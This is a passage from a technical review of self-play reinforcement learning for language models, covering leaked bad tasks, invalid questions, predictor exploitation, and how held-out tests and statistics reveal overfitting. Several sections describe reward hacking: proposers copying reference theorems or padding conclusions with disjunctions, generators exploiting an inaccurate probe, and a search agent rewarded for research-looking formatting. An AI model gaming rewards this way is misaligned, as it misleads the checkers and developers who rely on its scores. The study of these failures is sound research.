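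With 5% leakage, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while held-out accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage but dropped to 0.004 at 40%. The problem was therefore visible in the training gap well before it showed in held-out accuracy, but developers can calculate that gap only if they have the true outputs.

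A broader test would have hidden the collapse from anyone who compared the model only with its score before training. At 40% leakage, the model averaged 0.329 on a mixed set of tasks, some of them easier than the training tasks or unlike them. This was slightly above its score of 0.313 before training, and the average fell below 0.313 only at 70% leakage. Comparing the model with the leak-free run, which reached 0.619, would have revealed a problem.

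These percentages are shares of the failing programs, and the share of bad tasks in the training pool can be much higher. If nine in ten proposals failed the check and 5% of those were admitted anyway, bad tasks would make up 31% of the admitted tasks.

Wrong answer keys did much less damage in Zhu and Kang's fixed datasets. Pu and colleagues argue that self-play amplifies errors because bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next. However, their leakage runs all rewarded agreement. They had no matching runs that checked the solver against true outputs, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from this feedback loop and how much from the reward.

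Bad tasks still did harm when they leaked in only after the model had learned from clean ones. In a further run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. By step 500 it had recovered only to 0.481. Surprisingly, this is much worse than the result with 5% leakage from the start. Late leakage may do more harm, or results may vary a good deal between runs, and it would take repeated runs to find out which.

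### Stable runs that run out of new tasks

A run can avoid collapse and still stop improving. When the filter was on and both rewards used true outputs, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new tasks. It then rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver practised on old tasks, and levelled off. In the strict run of the leakage experiment, only about 0.7% of the 128 proposals per step were entering the pool late in training, or roughly one new task per step.

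Loosening the filter didn't solve the shortage. The share of proposals entering the pool stayed flat up to 20% leakage and rose only in runs that had collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that requiring tasks to match the solver's ability caused the shortage, and they suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, propose a more basic limit: training with the *Absolute Zero* method can only make a solution more likely if the original model could already produce it. They compared models trained this way with the untrained originals. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each. The originals did slightly better when allowed many, but the difference was not statistically significant. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the limit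 applies to solutions too rare to appear during training. Well-chosen easier tasks could make such solutions more common.

### Questions that no program can check

Running code checks the answer to a programming task, but many mathematics questions in ordinary language have no such check. R-Zero, an earlier self-play method, treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It keeps only questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, to avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard.

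Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 in the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth. They used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge samples of 200 questions. The share of valid questions dropped from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and among the questions that passed the agreement filter it was 27.64%.

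The filter was therefore making the training set worse. This is probably because ambiguous questions split the solver's answers enough to fall in the range the filter accepts, while the filter rejects many sound questions because the solver's answers agree too much.

To measure the harm directly, Li and colleagues trained on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then on the same set with those 507 repaired. The average score was 46.54 with the original set and 49.91 with the repaired one. The invalid questions thus cancelled almost all the gain over the untrained model, but one round of training on them did not push the model below its starting point. Wrong answer keys probably also contributed to the later fall. By round ten, the solver's most common answer was right for only 2.06% of the valid questions, counting missing answers as wrong.

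The proposed remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reply that a question is invalid when it finds a flaw. If at least five of nine replies reject a question, the proposer loses reward and the question is not used for training. A second check discourages repeated questions. With both checks, the score reached 51.92 in round ten. Removing the validity check still led to a late collapse, while removing the repetition check led to only a mild decline.

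Even in round ten, the solver recognized 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set, so a single reply would have missed about 14%. Pu and colleagues' runs also did not collapse when a similar share of invalid questions got through. But R-Quest's validity training used labels from GPT-5.6-Sol, so the method doesn't rely entirely on self-training.

### Many versions of the same question

Valid questions can still become repetitive. In the R-Zero training sample that Li and colleagues examined, the five most common types of question made up 17% of the first round and 69% of the fifth.

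R-Zero does penalize repetition, but it groups questions by shared wording. The largest type of question was spread over 22 of these groups, so each question of that type drew only a small penalty. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies this weakness and a second one: the penalty covers only the current batch, so a proposer can repeat the same kind of question from one batch to the next without penalty.

R-Quest instead has a frozen copy of the original model compare each question with eight others from the batch, and rejects it if any of them asks for essentially the same task. If a share *p* of the batch is of the same type, the chance of passing is approximately

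$$(1-p)^8$$

A question passes 43% of the time if its type makes up 10% of the batch, but only 6% of the time if its type makes up 30%. The five most common types then made up 24% of the sample in round five. Comparing each question with 16 others reduced repetition further but lowered mathematics scores, perhaps because it also rejected harder versions of familiar questions.

### Generators that exploit a cheap predictor

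Measuring a task's difficulty takes several solver attempts, and a single attempt at a software bug can take tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced these attempts with a probe, a small classifier whose input is a frozen model's internal activity as the model processes a task.

They first had a solver attempt a large set of tasks eight times each, and counted a task as useful if one to three attempts succeeded. The probe learned to predict which tasks were useful, and a generator then learned to write valid tasks that the probe rated highly. Neither the solver nor the probe changed while the generator trained, so the generator faced a fixed opponent.

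On programming tasks for a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of useful tasks doubled, as measured by real attempts. But 73.5% of the new tasks were about sorting and ordering. The probe was only 65% accurate on a balanced test, so a generator that optimizes for the probe's ratings can drift towards tasks the probe overrates. The measure of usefulness doesn't detect the repetition because it scores each task separately, regardless of how many similar tasks there are.

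The researchers tried to fix this by adding a second probe, trained to give low ratings to valid tasks that the first probe had rated highly but that proved too easy or too hard. The generator then received the lower of the two probes' scores. The table compares this method with the original and with a pair of probes that had no special training on mistakes. All figures are percentages of generated tasks.

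| Generator | Useful | Valid | In the commonest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.1 | 66.5 | 31.8 |
| One probe | 20.0 | 90.9 | 73.5 |
| Two ordinary probes | 17.3 | 83.5 | 68.5 |
| Second probe trained on mistakes | 15.3 | 84.0 | 32.1 |

The repair restored variety to its original level but lost nearly half of the gain in useful tasks. This result also comes from one training run, while the other rows are averages over three. The second probe doesn't work alone. When it supplied the whole reward, the generator moved to very easy text-handling exercises. The solver got 88.6% of them right on all eight attempts, and only 1.8% were useful.

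Copying is another way to exploit a predictor. *CompassPlay* scores a task by the direction in which training on it would move the solver's weights. If *g* is that direction and *g*<sub>ref</sub> is the direction for a reference problem, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

In the theorem-proving experiment, the reference was a theorem the solver had already proved. The proposer's prompt contained this theorem, so the proposer could easily match its direction by repeating it. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible proposals were near-copies, and many differed from the original only in their names. Multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording kept the share of near-copies below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards.

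The copying wasted effort but did not ruin the run. Over much of training, the copying version had solved an average of three more of the 3,323 target theorems than a version with an ordinary difficulty reward. The repaired version had solved about 14 more. In the coding experiment, the proposer's prompt did not include the reference problems, and the method needed no such correction.

### A guide for the proposer

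Reliable checking of answers doesn't prevent this drift either. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same 7-billion-parameter set-up in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one. The solver can't earn a reward for a false theorem, because a false theorem has no proof.

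The proposer still found low-quality theorems that earned high rewards. When its reward depended only on difficulty, over 80% of its theorems eventually had a disjunction as their conclusion ("A or B or C"), compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. Conclusions also grew to almost ten times their usual length. Proving such a statement can take several tries because the solver must find an alternative that holds, but practising on these statements helps little with the target theorems.

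Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third role, a guide, which scores each proposed theorem for relevance from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4 and redundancy from 0 to 1. The guide's reward is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr)$$

A theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero, no matter how relevant it is. One with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions scores 6. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward.

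With the guide, theorems kept roughly the length and form of the targets. The solver proved more targets at every stage than without the guide, although it had fewer solvable theorems to practise on. Curves fitted to the results predict that it would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point gap is small, given that refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the predicted limit by about 1.1 points.

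Aiming the proposer at unsolved theorems seems to have mattered more. When the proposer had no guide and no targets in its prompt, training did no better on the targets than reinforcement learning without a proposer. A frozen proposer that saw the targets helped, but less than one that kept learning, even when the learning one had no guide. The solver soon mastered most of what the frozen proposer could write, which left fewer and fewer useful theorems.

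The full method also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This comparison favors self-play, because the researchers selected theorems that ordinary training had failed to prove, and a second run of ordinary training might have solved some of them too. Self-play also had about twice as many attempts.

The guide doesn't learn. Bailey and colleagues based its rubric on flaws they found in theorems from a long trial run, and instructed it to mark down theorems with those flaws. A proposer could still find a flaw that nobody had noticed, and Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a guide that learns too.

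### When the solver's attempts become too alike

A proposer that is rewarded only for tasks the solver sometimes solves earns little when the solver's attempts stop varying. Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO. The solver's entropy fell quickly, and its solve rates clustered at zero and one. The proposer then received almost no reward and stopped learning, and the predicted final result was essentially the same as with CISPO alone.

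Their main method avoids this by training only on correct proofs of theorems that the solver proves no more than half the time. The solver's entropy then stayed stable, and the proposer could write theorems with a range of solve rates.

Freezing the proposer may also slow the loss of entropy. Chae and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained by the *Absolute Zero* method kept higher entropy when it wasn't updated for its work as proposer. They suggest that updating one set of weights for both roles doubles the pressure on the model. A simpler explanation is that the model trained less. In *CompassPlay*'s version of solver-only training, for instance, each step trains on about a third as many tokens. Higher entropy doesn't guarantee better results, since Zhao and colleagues' solver-only run scored 1.4 points below full self-play.

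The model's entropy was consistently higher when it was proposing than when it was solving. Chae and colleagues suggest that encouraging more varied proposals could help preserve entropy, but rewarding a 50% solve rate had little effect on entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%. Bailey and colleagues, whose proposer and solver have separate weights, found that practice on the proposer's theorems seemed to steady the solver's entropy. A learning proposer may therefore speed up or slow the loss of variety depending on whether it shares weights with the solver.

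## What held-out tests can and cannot show

In several of the runs above, held-out tests revealed failures that the in-training reward did not. But held-out scores are noisy, and their meaning depends on how closely the test resembles the training tasks and how reliably the answers are graded.

### A procedure for spotting overfitting

A developer who wants to know whether a run is overfitting can proceed as follows:

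1. Before training, set aside a validation set for monitoring the run and a separate final test set.
2. Save the model at regular intervals and score every checkpoint on the validation set in the same way.
3. Plot these scores beside the in-training reward.
4. Repeat the whole run with several random seeds.
5. Choose a checkpoint by its validation score, and only then score it on the final test set.

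*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) tested models on held-out tasks every five steps as they learned to write code that a program could prove correct. The reward gave partial credit, so it could have risen without any more code passing in full, but the held-out scores showed that more code did pass. In one run, the held-out pass rate climbed from 3.1% to 68.8%. The test sets had only 58 to 129 tasks, so a single task moved the score by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

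The final test set is needed because choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. Suppose a model has stopped changing, and each checkpoint's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best of ten checkpoints will then score about three points too high on average. Real checkpoints share some of their errors, which makes the bias smaller. *ReSI-Math* (2026) chose checkpoints using 96 problems from each of two benchmarks, so it also reported results without those problems.

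The same luck can make performance appear to decline. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run whose validation reward peaked at 0.581 at step 430 and ended at 0.539, while the training reward reached 0.752. This may be overfitting, but the peak is the highest of more than 80 noisy scores, so a later score would probably be lower even if the model had not changed. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), the last checkpoint had the best validation score in only 3 of 18 runs, which could easily happen on a flat but noisy curve. Scoring the peak and final checkpoints again on fresh tasks would show whether a decline is real.

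A model may also have seen a public benchmark's questions before or during training. *PRISM* (2026) avoided this by testing two models on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, which appeared after all their training had ended. But an AIME test set has only 30 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

### When the training tasks change

In co-evolving training, the reward during training depends on both the solver's skill and the difficulty of the latest tasks. The solver could therefore improve while its reward falls, if the tasks get harder fast enough.

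| | Questions from step 50 | Questions from step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver from step 50 | 70% | 45% |
| Solver from step 150 | 85% | 65% |

The training log would record 70% at step 50 and 65% at step 150, but the later solver does better than the earlier one on both sets of questions. Both solvers do worse on the later questions than on the earlier ones.

Chae and colleagues ran part of this test on the *Absolute Zero* method. They took 800 questions from different points in training and had the same trained model attempt each one eight times. The model solved fewer of the later questions and wrote longer answers to them. The solver stayed the same, so the questions must have changed. Faulty questions would also lower the solve rate, but wrong answer keys are unlikely here because Python supplied the answers. Lu and colleagues could use the same test to check whether harder questions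 caused the dip in their search agent's reward.

Rewards from different runs may not be comparable, even when the tasks are the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compares a reward for exact answers with one that gives partial credit for overlapping words and 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer. In one set of runs, the partial-credit reward peaked at 0.358 and the exact-answer reward at 0.216. But the share of exactly correct training answers peaked slightly lower with the partial-credit reward, at 20.5% compared with 21.6%.

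### Near and distant tests

What a falling score suggests depends on how far the test is from the training tasks.

| Held-out set | Example for a search agent | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same generator | Fresh questions from the frozen question writer | Memorized tasks, a flawed reward or unstable training |
| New benchmark in the same domain | Search questions that people wrote | Habits that suit only the training generator |
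| Distant domain | Mathematics or coding | Forgetting, or a trade-off between skills |

If an agent's score falls on human-written questions, this suggests narrow habits only if the agent still does well on fresh questions from its own generator. If it gets worse at those too, the problem is more basic. Averaging scores over tests close to the training questions and tests far from them can hide the difference, as it hid a collapse in one of the leakage experiments.

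In the search experiment, NQ is closer to the training material than 2Wiki because some of the answers used in training came from NQ's training set, although the questions are new. Unfamiliar material might have explained a drop on 2Wiki alone, but the solver-only agent's NQ score fell too. The agent had probably either memorized its training questions or learned habits that suited only the frozen question writer. Testing it on new questions from that writer would help to separate these explanations.

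*Mirage or Method?* (2025) shows how much the choice of test can matter. Models trained on one logic puzzle became more accurate on puzzles of the same kind but had trouble with other kinds. A developer who tested only puzzles of the same kind would have concluded that the models were learning to reason about logic puzzles in general.

### New questions, same faulty grader

Held-out questions do little to reveal overfitting to a grader if the same grader also scores the test. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a grader scored a model's medical answers against lists of criteria during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the training grader's score and an independent score rose together until about step 240. The independent score then fell from a peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. With science questions, the independent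 score fell 22 points from its peak.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a held-out decline in repeated runs and identifies its cause. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 held-out tasks. After 150 steps of training with an exact checker, it averaged 0.871 over two seeds. With a flawed checker, its true score fell to 0.667, although the score from that checker was 0.940. The starting model was the same, so the decline came from the checker rather than from training on a fixed set of tasks.

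A third version rewarded only the final outcome, and 137 of its 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true score barely moved, ending at 0.714 with a spread of 0.024. This fits the argument that a vanishing signal stalls learning but does not by itself make a model worse.

Search agents can decline in the same way. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent that answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right at step 500 but only 19.9% at step 1,000, while its training score rose to about 0.50. The reward was higher for behaviour that looked like good research, such as tidy formatting and apparent support from sources, and the agent learned to do more of it.

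None of these 2026 studies shows, over repeated seeds, that training on fixed tasks with a sound checker lowers held-out scores. The decline in Lu and colleagues' search agent therefore still needs to be replicated. A loophole in the judge is a less likely cause of that decline, because a language-model judge also scored the benchmarks, and any wrong answers it accepted should have raised those scores too.

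### How large a difference has to be

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

for 500 questions at 45% accuracy, or 2.2 points. Bamboogle, with 125 questions instead of 500, has twice the error, 4.4 points. The standard error of the average over all seven search benchmarks is

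$$\frac{1}{7}\sqrt{6(2.2)^2 + (4.4)^2} \approx 1.0\ \text{point}$$

When two scores have independent errors of similar size, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either score alone. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least twice its standard error.

| Test | Standard error of a difference | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 5.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
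| One benchmark, 500 questions | 3.1 points | 0.3 standard errors | 1.7 standard errors |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 1.4 points | 0.7 standard errors | 3.7 standard errors |

Two equally good agents would differ by at least one point on the seven-benchmark average about half the time. They would differ by at least 5.3 points, the gap between the full search method and solver-only training, about once in 5,000 comparisons. On a single benchmark, even a 5.3-point gap would be weak evidence that one agent is better.

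These figures treat the two agents' errors as independent. If both agents answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference between them. If exactly one of the two agents is right on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the difference drops from 3.1 points to 2.0 on one benchmark, and from 1.4 to 0.9 on the average. Publishing results for each question lets others make this more precise comparison.

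The calculation estimates how the two saved models would compare on other questions. Even with more questions, it can't show whether a new pair of training runs would produce the same gap. A different seed changes the order of the tasks and the attempts that the model samples, and early differences can grow as each update affects the model's next attempts.

If training runs vary with a standard deviation of *s* points, the standard error of the difference between two single runs becomes

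$$\sqrt{2(1.0^2 + s^2)}$$

At *s* = 1.6, a gap of 5.3 points is only two standard errors. Repeated runs often vary less than that. In *SVR* (2026), a method for training models to check their own answers, average accuracy over seven benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across three seeds. But three runs give only a rough estimate. If results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.4 points. Results from safety training can vary far more, and one set of three runs had a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The 5.3-point gap is therefore clear for the two agents that Lu and colleagues tested, but probable and unconfirmed for the two training methods.

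### Gains after the reward saturates

Wang and colleagues' single-problem experiment is the main evidence that held-out scores can keep rising after the reward saturates. They ranked 1,209 mathematics problems by how much a model's accuracy on each varied during an earlier training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the top-ranked problem, which asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before this training, the model could usually complete every step except the final cube root.

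Training on the sail problem raised the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on a geometry problem raised it to 35.7%, and training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it to 35.9%. The average kept rising after training accuracy had saturated: by 3.4 points up to step 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem.

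Late in training, the model had clearly overfitted to its one training problem, the sail problem, which it answered with a mixture of correct working and multilingual gibberish. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it lost no accuracy on them, still scoring 74% on MATH500.

Wang and colleagues attribute the late gains to an entropy bonus, a training term that encourages varied output. It makes the model occasionally fail problems it has mastered, so some groups of attempts still have mixed rewards. Without it, scores improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and making the sampling more random added another 0.8.

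There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the right format, whether or not it was correct, the average still rose to 29.2%, a gain two-thirds as large as that from the sail problem. They also selected the checkpoints at steps 1,540 and 2,000 because these had the highest averages in their runs on the test benchmarks themselves. Three of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, so luck could account for part of the 3.4-point rise, though it is a less convincing explanation for the 9.9-point rise.

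The effect also depends on the model. A model that had learned from a larger model's reasoning got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but improved for longer when trained on 4 or 16. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to decline before step 200 in almost every set-up.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that most of the gain usually comes before the reward saturates. They trained models on eight problems and defined saturation as the first step at which the reward reached 99% of its maximum for the run. The table shows how many points the MATH500 score changed after training on mathematics.

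| Model | Saturation step | Gain before saturation | Best further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

The Llama model's scores after saturation were all lower than its score at saturation. But a different Llama model, trained on graph puzzles, gained 10.1 points on one held-out puzzle before saturation and another 7.1 after it.

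Rahman and colleagues argue that models that saturate quickly are memorizing answers, often with reasoning that doesn't support them. When they first taught a Llama base model to imitate written-out reasoning, it saturated more slowly and generalized better, but imitating only final solutions did not help. The experiment supports a link between slow saturation and better generalization, though better reasoning could have caused both.

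Later work also tried to get more out of mastered or very small training sets. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single specially designed problem combining several sciences worked better than training on larger datasets. Yang and colleagues kept adding newly mastered problems to a training pool and supplied deliberately wrong solutions for contrast. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22.1% to 32.7% in 80 steps, or about three more correct answers out of 30.

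### Predicting longer runs

Held-out scores from the early part of a run can help to predict the rest. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set aside 1,000 problems from a fixed set of about 53,000. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 problems 16 times. The researchers then fitted the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

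where *R*<sub>C</sub> is the held-out score after *C* GPU-hours of training, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score and *A* is the level at which the curve flattens out. The model has made half its eventual gain at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and *B* controls how quickly the rest follows. With *B* = 1.7, the value for their longest run, the model makes 76% of its gain by twice *C*<sub>mid</sub> and 91% by four times.

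Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run and correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000. The predicted ceiling was 0.645, and the scores levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as too small to be meaningful. The longer run also shows that a model can train on a fixed set of problems for thousands of steps without its held-out scores falling, at least when the problems are numerous and the checker is reliable.

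This curve can rise and flatten but never fall, so it can't predict overfitting. The 1,000 problems are also a near test, because they come from the same source as the training problems. When Khatri and colleagues used small batches, scores on these problems kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had stopped rising, so a forecast based only on the near test would have missed the plateau.

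### Early stopping as a cheap alternative

Early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score and abandoning the rest of the run, adds little computation. In the search experiment, each step involved 1,280 solver attempts, or at least 192,000 over a run. Scoring 20 checkpoints on 500 questions each would add 10,000 attempts, about 5%, and stopping early could save more than that.

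A 500-question test has an error of about two points, so one low score is not a good reason to stop training. It is safer to wait until several checkpoints in a row score below the earlier best.

When to stop training also depends on what the developer measures. Chen and colleagues compared training for 5, 10 and 20 passes through a mathematics dataset, using a method that gives correct attempts less weight than usual. The table shows the percentages of problems the model solved in a single attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

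| Training | OlympiadBench, 1 attempt | OlympiadBench, 256 attempts | MinervaMath, 1 attempt | MinervaMath, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| 10 passes | 37.3 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 78.3 |
| 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |

Stopping after five passes preserved more of the model's range but left single-attempt accuracy two to three points lower than training longer did, so a developer who cared only about the first answer would have had no reason to stop.

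Early stopping can undo a decline in performance, but it can't produce a better model than the best checkpoint in the run. That limit matters most when training on fixed tasks leads to a plateau. In Faro and colleagues' dice experiment, for example, no checkpoint from a fixed-pool run would have performed nearly as well as the runs that kept adding slightly harder problems.

Developers can also drop fixed tasks that the model already solves reliably. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem once the model's solve rate on it reached 90%, and the held-out score levelled off at a higher value. Because this filtering needs only a record of past attempts, it is a useful baseline for co-evolving training, as is early stopping. For a fair comparison, every method should have the same number of checkpoints, the same validation set for choosing among them and a final test set that wasn't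 used to choose.
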